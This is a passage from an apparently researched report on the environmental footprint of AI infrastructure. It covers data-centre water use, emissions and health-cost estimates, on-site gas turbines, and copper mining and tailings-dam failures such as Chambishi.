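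Aczel and colleagues compare the same figure with the basic domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa. The arithmetic is correct, but it is based on 20 litres per person per day, a bare minimum. The average American home uses 522 litres a day indoors. A litre that evaporates from a Brazilian reservoir could never have reached a tap in Niger, though the comparison suggests that data centres are taking water from people in the region.

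Water is heavy and cheap, so hardly anyone moves it far, and a town can use only what its own rivers and aquifers supply.

Suppose rain adds 10 millimetres of water a year, or 5 million cubic metres, to an aquifer under 500 square kilometres of dry country, and existing wells pump 4.5 million. A 100-megawatt data centre that evaporates 1.3 million cubic metres a year would push pumping above recharge by 0.8 million. If a tenth of the ground's volume is water that can drain out, the water table would drop by 1.6 centimetres a year, too little to notice for a long time. Ten such data centres would lower it by 25 centimetres a year, or 2.5 metres in a decade, enough to dry up shallow wells. Together they would use 13 million cubic metres a year, about 0.0003% of the world's water withdrawals.

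Tax breaks, cheap land and power lines attract data centres to the same places. The Water Foundation reports that two-thirds of new American data centre construction since 2022 has been in areas that already had high water stress.

### Iowa, Arizona and Oregon

Google's data centre at Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 4.9 billion litres of drinking water in 2024, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI. That is one of the company's largest totals, but it averages 155 litres a second, and the Missouri River carries several thousand times as much past the town.

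At Mesa, in the Arizona desert, Google has a permit to use up to 5.5 billion litres of water a year, nearly the same volume. Aczel and colleagues cite the permit as an example of pressure on a dry region. But Google said when it started building there that it would cool the site with air, which would take only a small fraction of the permitted water.

Few measurements of water use are available from dry regions. Trygve M. (2026), writing in *Analyst Notes* for the data group USAFacts, describes the American records as a little federal data and some local figures on individual projects, with nothing that combines them. Many large operators publish no figures for individual sites.

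One of the clearest cases is The Dalles, a semi-arid town in Oregon where Google has several data centres. The city went to court to keep Google's water use secret from a newspaper, then gave up and released the records. Google had used 355 million gallons (about 1.3 billion litres) in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water supply, and its use had nearly tripled in five years. Google used far less water there than in Council Bluffs, but a far larger share of the town's supply.

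Forecasts of water use can also be badly wrong. Aczel and colleagues report that Microsoft's complex at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used 84 million litres in 2021, against earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. Local farmers have opposed the complex since then. By contrast, the press release links Uruguay's 2023 drought, which made Montevideo's tap water unsafe to drink, with a Google data centre that was still only planned and had used no cooling water.

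A yearly total can also obscure peak demand. Cooling towers evaporate the most water on the hottest days, when lawns and farms also need water, and the town has to build pipes and treatment plants large enough for that peak. The Water Foundation notes that municipal systems supply 97% of data centres' water and that residents may pay for the upgrades. Of Masanet's 31 studies, only *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) estimated how much supply capacity the peaks require.

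### Taiwan's drought and the fabs

Fabs use extremely pure water, mainly to rinse wafers. A treatment plant filters tap water, forces it through membranes, removes the remaining dissolved salts and kills microbes with ultraviolet light. Making a litre of this ultrapure water takes about 1.5 litres of tap water. An advanced wafer needs several thousand litres in all. Much of that leaves as wastewater, whereas a cooling tower loses most of its water to evaporation.

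Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, depends on typhoons to fill its reservoirs. In 2020, no typhoon made landfall there for the first time in more than fifty years. As the reservoirs emptied, the government stopped irrigating about 74,000 hectares of farmland, roughly a fifth of the country's irrigated land, and compensated the farmers. In April 2021 it shut off household taps in Taichung and Miaoli for two days a week and ordered large industrial users there to cut their water use by 15%. TSMC, which has a large fab in Taichung, trucked in water and kept production going. Heavy rain ended the restrictions in June.

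The volumes only partly support the common claim that chipmakers took the farmers' water. TSMC's Taiwanese plants used about 70 million cubic metres in 2020. A rice crop needs water to a total depth of about a metre, so the idle land would have needed some 740 million cubic metres. Shutting every TSMC fab in Taiwan for a year would have freed enough water for perhaps a tenth of that land.

The order of the cuts is better evidence of a conflict. Farmers lost whole crops while fabs lost 15% of their water. The government could defend that choice, because a fab earns far more from a cubic metre of water than a paddy does. But it means that in a dry year the smaller user's supply can be safe while most of the shortage falls on farmers, or on a river with nobody to claim compensation for it.

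### What it costs to save water

Chipmakers have good reason to reuse water, because a fab that stops for lack of water loses far more than the water is worth. TSMC reports that it reuses more than 85% of its process water, excluding its cooling towers. Raising a reuse rate from 85% to 90% cuts fresh water use by a third, from 15 litres to 10 for every 100 litres a process needs. Since the drought, TSMC has also begun to use treated wastewater in Tainan. However, recycling leaves more concentrated waste, including any PFAS that the membranes hold back.

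The main alternative to evaporative cooling in data centres is the dry cooler, which works like a car radiator. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) finds that dry cooling can eliminate on-site water use but takes more electricity, because air removes heat less well than evaporation does and the chillers have to run harder.

If a 100-megawatt site switches to dry cooling and its overhead rises from 0.20 to 0.35 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt-hour of computing, it saves 1.3 billion litres of water a year but uses another 131 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. Generating that electricity evaporates about 260 million litres elsewhere, at 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, and emits 53,000 tonnes of CO2, at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. The net saving is still about a billion litres, which would justify the extra electricity and emissions in a desert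 but not beside the Missouri River.

In this example, saving a cubic metre of water takes about 100 kilowatt-hours, while desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes only three or four. A data centre on a coast with a polluting grid could therefore do less damage by evaporating desalinated water or treated sewage than by using no water, provided that someone disposes of the leftover brine safely. Inland sites have no seawater, and local rivers may already depend on treated sewage to keep flowing.

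The newest AI chips may weaken the trade-off because operators can cool them with liquid as warm as 45°C. Masanet notes that outside air of up to 40°C can cool a liquid to that temperature without a chiller, and the air in most climates stays below 40°C nearly all the time. A site cooled this way would use almost no water and little extra electricity. The Water Foundation, however, finds evaporative cooling especially common in newer, larger data centres. Both can be right, because warm-liquid designs are only now spreading and operators may keep cooling towers running for decades.

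### Harm to rivers and wildlife

Most of the evidence so far concerns competition for water among people. None of Masanet's 31 studies estimated what data centres' wastewater contains or how it affects living things, and only one estimated its volume. Research on wildlife is just beginning. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a paper from the same year that calls data centres an "emerging threat" to freshwater biodiversity in the United States.

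The best-documented ecological harm occurs at power plants. Plants that cool themselves with a single pass of river or sea water suck in fish, larvae and eggs, and trap larger animals against the intake screens. The EPA estimated in 2014 that American power plants and factories killed at least 2.1 billion fish, crabs and shrimp a year in this way. The warm water they return also holds less oxygen. Data centres share responsibility for this harm in proportion to the electricity they use from such plants. Plants with cooling towers withdraw far less water and kill far fewer fish, though they evaporate more.

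Pumping groundwater does damage that is harder to see. Before anyone drills a well, the rain that enters an aquifer eventually leaves through springs and stream beds. In the example above, wells were taking 90% of the recharge before the data centre arrived, so most of the springs would have shrunk or dried up even though the aquifer was officially in balance. Farms have caused most such losses worldwide. A data centre that also pumps groundwater adds to the damage, and it would be hard to prove which user dried out a particular spring.

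Cooling towers can also concentrate existing pollution in the water they discharge. If a tower takes in groundwater with 8 milligrams of nitrate per litre, just under the American drinking-water limit of 10, and evaporates three-quarters of it, the remaining water contains 32 milligrams per litre. In March 2026 Amazon agreed to pay $20.5 million to settle claims over nitrate pollution in north-eastern Oregon, where it runs data centres. Fertiliser and food processing account for most of the nitrate in that region's groundwater, and the settlement does not establish how much the data centres contributed.

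## What does powering AI add to air pollution and warming?

More than half of the world's electricity still comes from burning fossil fuels. The CO2 this releases warms the whole planet. Fine particles drift for hundreds of kilometres and shorten lives across a region, and nitrogen dioxide is worst for people within a few kilometres of a generator.

### The forecast to 2035

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of world electricity demand. AI-focused data centres would use 465 TWh of that, more than three times what they use now. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that generating electricity for data centres emitted about 180 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024. The IEA now expects these emissions to reach about 350 million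 tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of the power sector's emissions. That is also about 1% of the CO2 that all fuel burning emits today.

The IEA forecasts power use from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship. This makes the forecast for the next few years fairly reliable, because companies can't install more chips than manufacturers make. One estimate cited by the IEA is that current production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most 25 gigawatts (GW) of new AI servers a year through 2027. A new transformer also takes two to three years to arrive, and a grid connection can take five to ten.

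Announced projects are a much worse guide. In January 2026 the Texas grid operator had connection requests from large users totalling more than 230 GW, mostly for data centres, while the state's record demand is 85 GW.

The forecast is much less certain after 2030. In the IEA's high-growth case, which assumes faster adoption and fewer bottlenecks, emissions would reach roughly 470 million tonnes in 2035. Growth could also stall, because the central case depends on $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030 and investors may not earn a return on it.

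The forecast also assumes cleaner power. In 2024 data centres used about 415 TWh and caused about 430 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. If they use at least 950 TWh in 2035, emissions of 350 million tonnes would mean no more than 370 grams per kilowatt-hour. If power became no cleaner, 950 TWh would cause about 410 million tonnes, and any growth in electricity use after 2030 would add to that.

### The warming from ten years of emissions

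The warming from CO2 is roughly proportional to the total amount people have emitted, whenever they emitted it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate in 2021 was 0.45°C per trillion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Emitting 350 million tonnes a year for ten years would add 3.5 billion tonnes, which would cause about 0.0016°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.0009 to 0.0022°C.

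Counting methane that leaks from gas wells and pipelines would make the figure of 3.5 billion tonnes somewhat larger. The figure also covers all data centres, including those that do no AI work. The world emits about that much from fuel in five weeks.

Data centres would barely change how fast everyone else has to cut emissions. To bring today's 35 billion tonnes a year down to zero in 25 years, the world would have to cut 1.4 billion tonnes every year. The 170 million tonnes that data centres are due to add by 2035 would cancel about six weeks of those cuts, though the effect of any industry with 1% of emissions would look similarly small. The IEA also expects data centres to be one of the few sectors, along with road transport and aviation, whose emissions rise by 2030.

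### Why efficiency hasn't cut electricity use

The energy used per AI task drops tenfold each year. Hardware efficiency rises by only about 40% a year, and the remaining factor of seven comes mostly from software. Developers train small models to match last year's large ones, use only part of a model for each word, and process many users' requests on each chip at once.

AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If each task took a tenth as much energy as before, they did about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of fixed difficulty. The IEA reports that the number of active users roughly tripled over the year, so work per user rose about fivefold. This calculation is rough because the electricity total includes training new models. Simple questions can't explain the increase. The IEA estimates that replacing every conventional web search with a short AI text answer would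 take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use.

When something takes less energy, it gets cheaper and people use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose new cars burn half as much fuel per kilometre and people drive 20% farther as a result. Fuel use drops by 40% instead of 50%, so the rebound cancels a fifth of the saving. With AI, extra use has more than cancelled the saving.

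But not all of the extra use is rebound. People also use AI more because it can do things it couldn't do a year ago, and some of that growth would have happened even if the cost hadn't fallen.

The shortage of chips has a similar effect. A company that halves its energy per task keeps all its servers running, because it has customers waiting and can serve twice as many with the same machines. While the shortage lasts, the number of installed chips determines electricity use, so the IEA can forecast it from server shipments without knowing how many questions people will ask.

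### Coal plants that run harder and close later

Carbon dioxide emissions from American power plants rose by 58 million tonnes, or 4%, in 2025. *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (US Energy Information Administration, 2026) lists data centres among the causes, along with a hot summer and new factories. Total electricity generation grew by 119 TWh. Coal generation rose by 85 TWh and solar by 75 TWh, while gas generation fell by 64 TWh.

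The EIA's figures imply that coal emits about 920 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and gas about 360. Replacing 64 TWh of gas power with coal therefore added about 36 million tonnes, more than half of the increase. Bittle (2026) explains in *Data centers are slowing America's shift away from coal* that coal became cheaper relative to gas as gas exports grew. The rest came mainly from growth in demand that new wind and solar power didn't cover.

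Data centres' share of the 58 million tonnes depends on the accounting method. They used about 70 TWh more worldwide in 2025, and if half of that was in the United States, they caused about 30% of the growth in American generation. Average accounting assigns every user the grid's average emissions, about 360 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, so those 35 TWh account for about 13 million tonnes. Marginal accounting counts only emissions from the plants that ran harder to meet the new demand, which would be 32 million tonnes if all of those plants burned coal. The true figure is probably between the two, and it varies by region. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, utilities almost doubled their coal generation in 2025.

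Higher demand also slows coal's decline. According to EUCI, a training company for the power industry, the EIA forecasts that coal generation will fall by 9.3% over two years, but by only 5% if demand grows faster.

The connection with delayed closures is weaker. At the start of 2025, owners planned to close 8.5 GW of coal plants that year. They closed 2.6 GW, the least since 2010, and postponed another 4.8 GW, according to the EIA's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026). The EIA attributes much of the delay to federal emergency orders, which the government justified by citing strain on the grid. Bittle notes that the plants under these orders have run less than before. The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, the first major plant to get an order, generated less in each of the three latest quarters than a year earlier. Plants that seldom run emit little,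 so delayed closures do not explain the rise in coal emissions, but they do leave more coal capacity ready for the next rise in demand.

### Gas turbines at the data centre

Some developers build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counts 189 GW of American gas capacity in development to power data centres directly. Much of it may never be built. Global Energy Monitor (2026), which published the count, found that more than half of these projects had no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

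A gas turbine at a data centre usually emits more CO2 per kilowatt-hour than a large modern gas plant, which uses its hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. A simple-cycle turbine loses that heat, but it is easier to get while larger machines have waiting lists of several years.

Isolated plants also need spare machines, because no other power station can take over if a turbine fails. The IEA estimates that on-site plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand. For example, a site that needs 100 megawatts could run four 25-megawatt turbines and keep a fifth turbine for maintenance and a sixth for breakdowns, which gives it 50% more capacity than it needs. When all six run, each runs at about two-thirds of full power and burns more gas per kilowatt-hour. An AI data centre's demand can also swing by more than half of its capacity within a second, too fast for a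 turbine to follow, so the IEA regards batteries as a critical part of such sites.

Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, calculated that 99 proposed on-site plants, with 126 GW of capacity, would emit 318 million tonnes of CO2 a year if they ran at 60% of capacity. That is nearly as much as the IEA expects from all the world's data centres in 2035, but Day and Chediak say that not all of the plants are likely to go ahead. At the same emissions per GW, the IEA's 15 to 27 GW would emit about 40 to 70 million tonnes a year. The IEA's forecast would be badly wrong only if most of the proposed plants were built.

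The local effect of these turbines is already measurable. In Southaven, Mississippi, on the Tennessee border, turbines power Colossus 2, a data centre for Elon Musk's AI company. The fleet had grown to about 1.5 GW by May 2026. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs and worsens asthma. They compared the air within 5 kilometres of the turbines with the air in similar areas 10 to 20 kilometres away, for the same days and hours in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

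From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half. It was the most unusual increase in 656 American urban locations since 2020. The increase grew as more turbines arrived, and its location shifted with the wind. The two nearest power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it. About 116,000 people live in the affected area. Most are Black, and two-thirds live in Tennessee. The satellites measure the whole lower atmosphere rather than the air at street level, and the nearest active ground monitor is 25 kilometres away, so the study can't show whether nitrogen dioxide exceeded the federal limit.

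Most of this pollution was avoidable. A catalytic filter cuts nitrogen oxide emissions from about 0.46 kilograms per megawatt-hour to 0.04 by using ammonia to turn the oxides into nitrogen and water. Mississippi allowed turbines without filters under its rules for temporary equipment, and these generated 78% of the fleet's power and 98% of its nitrogen oxides. Qiang and colleagues estimate that, over 30 years, filters on new turbines would prevent damage worth about one and a half times their cost. The missing filters are therefore a clear case of an externality.

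They estimate that the fleet causes 4.4 early deaths a year, or about 8.5 using a more recent study of how deadly particles are. More than 80% of the deaths would be outside Mississippi, because nitrogen oxides take hours to turn into fine particles and the wind carries them away in that time. The estimate leaves out asthma, ozone and the particles that come straight from the turbines.

The emission rates imply that the fleet generated about 590 megawatts on average. If the IEA's 15 to 27 GW ran at 60% of capacity with the same mix of turbines, and similar numbers of people lived downwind, the pollution would cause roughly 70 to 120 early deaths a year. With filters on every turbine, the number would be closer to ten.

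### Where the figure of 1,300 deaths comes from

The most quoted estimate of the health damage is that by 2028 American data centres will cost the public $11.7 to $20.9 billion a year and cause up to 1,300 early deaths. *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers*, by the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, attributes the estimate to a 2026 study. That study revises a December 2024 paper by Han, Wu and colleagues, in *Health-Informed Computing*. Caltech's announcement of the first version, *Air Pollution and the Public Health Costs of AI*, gave 2030 as the date for the 1,300 deaths, which the revision changed to 2028.

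Han and colleagues divided the American grid into 14 regions and worked out data centres' share of electricity use in each. They then assigned data centres the same share of the pollution from that region's power plants. They also added pollution from backup diesel generators, which they assumed emit 10% of what their permits allow. They used COBRA, an EPA screening model, to estimate how far the pollution would spread and how much it would add to the fine particles in each county's air.

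The last step estimates how many deaths the particles cause. In the formulas Han and colleagues used, an extra 0.1 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre raises the death rate by 0.06% to 0.11%. In a county with 9,000 deaths a year, that is about six to ten more. The figure comes from a model, not from death certificates, so nobody can identify those people.

The range of $11.7 to $20.9 billion reflects two scenarios for electricity use in 2028 and does not include scientific uncertainty. American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023. Reaching the low scenario of 325 TWh would require growth of 13% a year, and reaching the high scenario of 580 TWh would require 27%. If use grew at 17% a year, the worldwide rate in 2025, it would reach about 390 TWh, much nearer the low scenario. The estimate of 1,300 deaths applies only to the high scenario.

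Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, independently estimates that US data centers caused $24.6 billion in damage in 2025, $20 billion from climate change and $4.6 billion from air pollution. The estimate uses a different pollution model and data on about 2,800 individual sites. The air pollution damage is about $18 per megawatt-hour, about half of the $38 that Han and colleagues' 2023 figures imply.

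Much of the gap comes from the value placed on each death. Muller uses about $10 million, while Han and colleagues' costs come to about $15 million per death, including the cost of illnesses. Dividing Muller's total by $10 million gives about 460 deaths, so the two estimates differ less in deaths per unit of electricity than in cost.

| Estimate | Electricity (TWh) | Early deaths a year | Deaths per TWh |
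|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 2023 | 176 | 433 | 2.5 |
| Han and colleagues, 2028, low growth | 325 | 705 | 2.2 |
| Han and colleagues, 2028, high growth | 580 | 1,262 | 2.2 |
| Muller, 2025 | 251 | About 460 | 1.8 |
| Qiang and colleagues, Southaven turbines | About 5 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

Applying these whole-grid rates to 390 TWh gives an estimate of about 700 to 850 deaths in 2028. The Southaven rate is lower mainly because burning gas emits almost no sulphur dioxide, which coal plants emit in large amounts and which also forms fine particles. Per unit of electricity, even poorly controlled turbines may cause fewer deaths than the average grid, although they are worse for people living nearby.

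Han and colleagues' estimate could be too high or too low. The emissions data in COBRA reflect regulations as of May 2018. If power plants have become cleaner than the EPA then expected, the estimate is too high, and if plant closures keep being delayed, it may be too low. The estimate leaves out on-site gas plants and chip factories. Backup generators make little difference to the national total because they account for only about 8% of the cost, though a long regional blackout could make them emit about ten times as much. Both studies use average accounting, which understates the harm wherever new demand mostly makes coal plants generate more power.

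Masley, a blogger who has examined the estimate, thinks readers easily mistake it for a large national problem. By Masley's count, outdoor air pollution kills about 83,000 Americans a year, so 850 deaths would be about 1% of the total. Han and colleagues also call the national impact modest. Both Masley and Han's team stress that the harm is concentrated. Costs per household in the worst-affected county are about seven times the national average, and several of the hardest-hit counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in Virginia. Not all of the harm is due to AI, since cryptocurrency mining accounts for a fifth of the electricity in Muller's total and a quarter of the damage.

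Operators could reduce the harm by moving work between sites. Han and colleagues simulated this for 13 American data centres belonging to one technology company, assuming each site could use up to 50% more power than usual. Sending work to the places where pollution did least harm cut the health cost by about a quarter, from $393 million to about $290 million, and barely changed carbon emissions or electricity bills. Choosing sites only to cut carbon emissions raised the health cost slightly, because the company's sites with cleaner air tended not to be those with low-carbon power.

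### Electricity for the fabs

A large chip factory can draw 100 megawatts, about as much as a big data centre. More than 80% of the world's chip-making capacity is in Asia, where many grids still depend on coal and gas. Making AI chips used 0.984 TWh of electricity in 2024, according to a Greenpeace estimate reported by the Malay Mail. Greenpeace forecasts about 37 TWh in 2030, equivalent to 4% of data centres' projected electricity use that year.

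That forecast looks too high. It requires electricity use to grow 38-fold in six years, while the IEA expects shipments of AI chips to grow only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. Larger chips and more memory could account for some of the gap but probably not most of it.

Forecasts of the whole chip industry's emissions are much larger. *Semiconductor Emissions Are Exploding* (2025), from the market research firm TechInsights, forecasts growth from the equivalent of 190 million tonnes of CO2 in 2026 to 247 million in 2030, including process gases, electricity and materials. Google's *How we're engaging the semiconductor industry to accelerate decarbonization* (2026) gives 277 million tonnes for 2030, citing another edition of the same forecast.

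Most of those emissions come from chips for phones, cars and other products. The IEA expects manufacturers to ship about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030. That is equivalent to 16 million Nvidia H100s, at about 1.25 kilowatts per card including its share of the server. At 225 kilograms each, making them would emit about 4 million tonnes. Greenpeace's forecast implies about 17 million tonnes from the electricity used to make AI chips alone, if the grids get no cleaner. By either figure, making AI chips would cause less than a tenth of the industry's emissions in 2030.

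### What AI could save

AI can also save energy. The IEA estimates that applications already in use could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy that the world's final users consume. That is about 3,600 TWh, almost four times what data centres are expected to use in 2030, though much of the saving would be in fuel rather than electricity. In its 2025 analysis, the IEA estimated that AI could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035. That is four times data centres' expected emissions, so a quarter of the cut would be enough to offset them.

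The applications are mostly modest improvements to existing equipment. Better control of heating and cooling can save about 10% of a building's energy, and better route planning can save 5% to 10% of a vehicle's. Other systems adjust the fuel mix in cement kilns or find methane leaks in satellite images.

The IEA warns that "there is currently no momentum" that would ensure widespread adoption of these applications. Many buildings and factories lack the sensors and digital controls the software needs, and energy companies told the agency that a shortage of digital skills was their biggest barrier. Rebound effects could also cancel some of the savings, for instance if self-driving cars draw passengers away from trains. The IEA also expects faster economic growth from AI to raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, about as much as the applications might save.

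These savings also depend little on the build-out. Software that controls a building's heating is usually small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so a company could adopt it without anyone building another large AI data centre. The case for crediting the build-out with savings is stronger if the newest models speed up research into batteries, materials or power plants, a possibility the IEA's estimate leaves out.

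Technology companies have more direct influence over their own emissions. They signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and data centre companies' contracts now cover almost half of the sector's electricity use. A contract cuts emissions only if the wind or solar farm would not have been built without it. Even then, a solar farm in Texas does not reduce air pollution downwind of a coal plant in West Virginia.

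## How much mining and waste does AI hardware cause?

Mining metal for data centres produces far more waste rock than metal, so most of the solid waste from AI hardware lies near mines and refineries. Discarded servers are a small part of it.

### Copper, gallium and rare earths

Besides steel and concrete, data centres need copper, aluminium, silicon, gallium, rare earths and battery minerals, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). Copper carries the power, gallium is used in efficient power converters, and rare earths are used in the strong magnets in fans and hard drives.

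The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, an investment research article, reports International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres would need 512,000 tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon in 2030. Each amount is about 2% of total world demand for that material in 2024. The equivalent figures are 3% for rare earths and 11% for gallium. The shares of 2030 demand would be a little lower, because other users' demand is growing too. The estimates cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work. In June 2026 the IEA said its data centre outlook to 2030 was still close to its 2025 one, so the estimates have probably not changed much.

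S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that most new data centres contain 30 to 40 tonnes of copper per megawatt, including backup equipment, and that companies will add up to 30 GW a year through 2030. At 30 GW a year, that is 0.9 to 1.2 million tonnes of copper annually, about twice the IEA's figure. Mining companies and Google paid for the study, and it assumes that power shortages won't limit construction.

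The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that counting on-site generation and new grid lines brings metal use to three or four times the amount inside the data centre (Jardim 2026, *Grid infrastructure requirements reshape base metals demand outlook to 2040*). Multiplying the IEA's 512,000 tonnes of copper by three or four gives 1.5 to 2 million tonnes, or 5% to 7% of the copper the world used in 2025. This estimate is probably too high, since much of the extra metal is aluminium.

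Gallium has the largest share but causes the least new mining. The IEA notes that it is mainly a by-product of aluminium and zinc production, so refiners can get more of it by processing liquids they already have. Because China refines 95% of the world's gallium, the metal is a bigger concern for chip supply than for the landscape.

### The ore behind the copper

Copper ore is mostly worthless rock. The grade is the percentage of copper in it, and mills lose some of that copper during processing. With a grade of 0.6% and a recovery of 87%, the copper for data centres in 2030 would take:

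512,000 ÷ (0.006 × 0.87) ≈ 98 million tonnes of ore

Miners dug up about 8 billion tonnes of critical-mineral ore in 2024, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). The ore mined for data centres' copper would be about 1.2% of that total. Batteries and motors for electric vehicles accounted for 320 million tonnes, more than three times as much as data centres' copper.

Data centres could need more ore than this. About 85% of the 8 billion tonnes was copper ore, and mines produce roughly 23.7 million tonnes of copper a year, or about 290 tonnes of ore per tonne of copper. The calculation above implies only about 190. At the higher ratio, data centres would need nearly 150 million tonnes of ore. Scrap from old products meets about 15% of copper demand, though, which would reduce either estimate by about a seventh.

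Open-pit miners also have to remove the rock on top of the ore. The table uses an assumed ratio of two tonnes of this waste rock for each tonne of ore, though the real ratio varies a lot between mines.

| Copper in the ore | Ore for 512,000 tonnes of copper | Ore and waste rock together |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (South American average in 2000) | 45 million tonnes | 136 million tonnes |
| 0.7% (South American average now) | 84 million tonnes | 252 million tonnes |
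| 0.6% | 98 million tonnes | 294 million tonnes |
| 0.4% | 147 million tonnes | 441 million tonnes |

Halving the grade doubles the ore needed, and with it the waste and most of the energy and water used for grinding. Grades fall because miners take the richest and shallowest rock first. There are exceptions, such as the Kamoa-Kakula mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which opened in 2021 with a grade of 5.9%. At that grade, 10 million tonnes of ore would be enough.

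At S&P Global's figure of 35 tonnes of copper per megawatt, an Nvidia H100 and its share of the server require about 44 kilograms of copper, which takes more than 8 tonnes of ore to produce. Nearly all of that copper is in the data center's wiring and cooling.

Wood Mackenzie expects aluminium use inside data centres to peak at 600,000 to 900,000 tonnes a year, around 1% of the world's new aluminium. Making that much would leave roughly 1.6 to 2.4 million tonnes of red mud a year.

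### How mines damage land and water

A mine destroys the habitat under its pit, waste heaps and ponds. Mine sites cover less than 0.1% of the world's land, but the roads and towns that come with them spread the clearing further. In the Brazilian Amazon, researchers found extra forest loss up to 70 kilometres from mine boundaries.

Acid drainage can do more harm than the clearing. Many copper ores contain pyrite, a compound of iron and sulphur that is stable deep underground. After miners crush the rock, air and rain turn the pyrite into rust and sulphuric acid, and bacteria speed this up. A tonne of pyrite can yield about 1.6 tonnes of acid. The 98 million tonnes of ore would leave about 96 million tonnes of tailings, the finely ground waste. If 1% of that were pyrite, the tailings could eventually produce 1.6 million tonnes of acid, and neutralising it would take about the same weight of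 limestone. Some rock contains enough natural lime to neutralise the acid. Where the rock doesn't, the acid dissolves copper and other metals, and copper harms fish at concentrations hundreds of times lower than the limit for drinking water. A mine can leak acid for centuries after it closes.

Companies store wet tailings behind dams, which they often build partly from the tailings and raise every few years. In the cheapest design, called upstream construction, each new section of wall rests on waste that has settled behind the old one. If that waste is too wet, it can suddenly lose its strength and flow like a liquid. This happened in 2019 at Brumadinho in Brazil, where the dam's collapse killed about 270 people and polluted the river below.

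Most of the world's dysprosium and terbium, rare earths that help magnets withstand heat, comes from clay hillsides in southern China and Myanmar. Miners drill holes in the hillsides and pour in a solution of ammonium sulphate. The ammonium takes the metals' place on the clay, and the metals flow out at the bottom. Producing a tonne of rare earths takes several tonnes of ammonium sulphate, much of which stays in the ground or drains into streams. Soaking the hillsides can also cause landslides. Data centres account for 3% of rare-earth demand, so they are a minor cause of this damage.

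### The collapse at Chambishi

On 18 February 2025, a tailings dam failed at Chambishi, in Zambia's copper-mining region. The dam belonged to Sino-Metals Leach Zambia, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company. According to Daily Maverick's *Chambishi tailings failure a canary in Zambia's Copperbelt* (2025), the company's plant has operated since 2006 and at first reprocessed waste from earlier mines. The plant uses sulphuric acid to dissolve leftover copper out of tailings, so the waste behind the dam was acidic.

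The best measurements of the spill come from *Environmental and Social Incident Impact Assessment Report for the Tailings Dam Failure* (Chilongo, Kampeshi and colleagues, 2025), which Zambia's environmental regulator commissioned. The liquid behind the dam had an average pH of 2.42, about 38,000 times as acidic as neutral water. It ran down a stream and a small river into the Kafue, one of Zambia's main rivers. The spill killed fish, burned crops and interrupted the water supply of Kitwe, a city of more than 600,000 people, for several days. The *Wall Street Journal* reported dead fish along 70 miles (about 110 kilometres) of the Kafue, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which also collects press reports in *Zambia residents sue China Nonferrous Mining over tailings spill*.

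Eight months later, Chilongo and colleagues tested river water at 512 points and took 1,188 soil samples. Acidity and metals in the water had mostly returned to their earlier levels, and the team blamed the remaining pollution largely on the region's many other mines. Fish were breeding again, though most were young. But about 5.35 square kilometres of soil still had raised levels of metals, and mud in the upper stream contained up to 1,240 milligrams of copper per kilogram. The company had spread lime to neutralise the acid, which makes dissolved metals settle into the mud. The river can therefore look clean while its bed stays polluted, and floods can stir the metals up again. This evidence suggests that the harm across the region was severe but short, while the local harm will last for years.

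The size of the spill is disputed. The official figure is 50,000 cubic metres, which Chilongo and colleagues took from the regulator's tender document. Drizit, a South African clean-up firm that Sino-Metals had hired to investigate, put it at 1.5 million tonnes, according to PBS's *A Chinese mining company is accused of covering up the extent of*. Drizit says Sino-Metals ended its contract a day before the final report was due. In a letter quoted by Claims Journal (2025), Drizit called the spill a "large-scale environmental catastrophe".

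Insurance Journal's *Toxic Spill at China-Owned Zambian Mine 30 Times Worse Than Estimated* (2025) reports that a company spokesman mocked Drizit for using social media footage and said the dam itself would show how much had escaped. His point about method is fair. The dam covers about 460,000 square metres, so losing 50,000 cubic metres would lower its surface by 11 centimetres on average. If the waste weighed 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre, Drizit's figure would mean a drop of more than 2 metres, a difference that would be easy to see in surveys from before and after the collapse. At that density, the estimates differ about 20-fold rather than the 30-fold in the title, because one is a volume and the other a weight.

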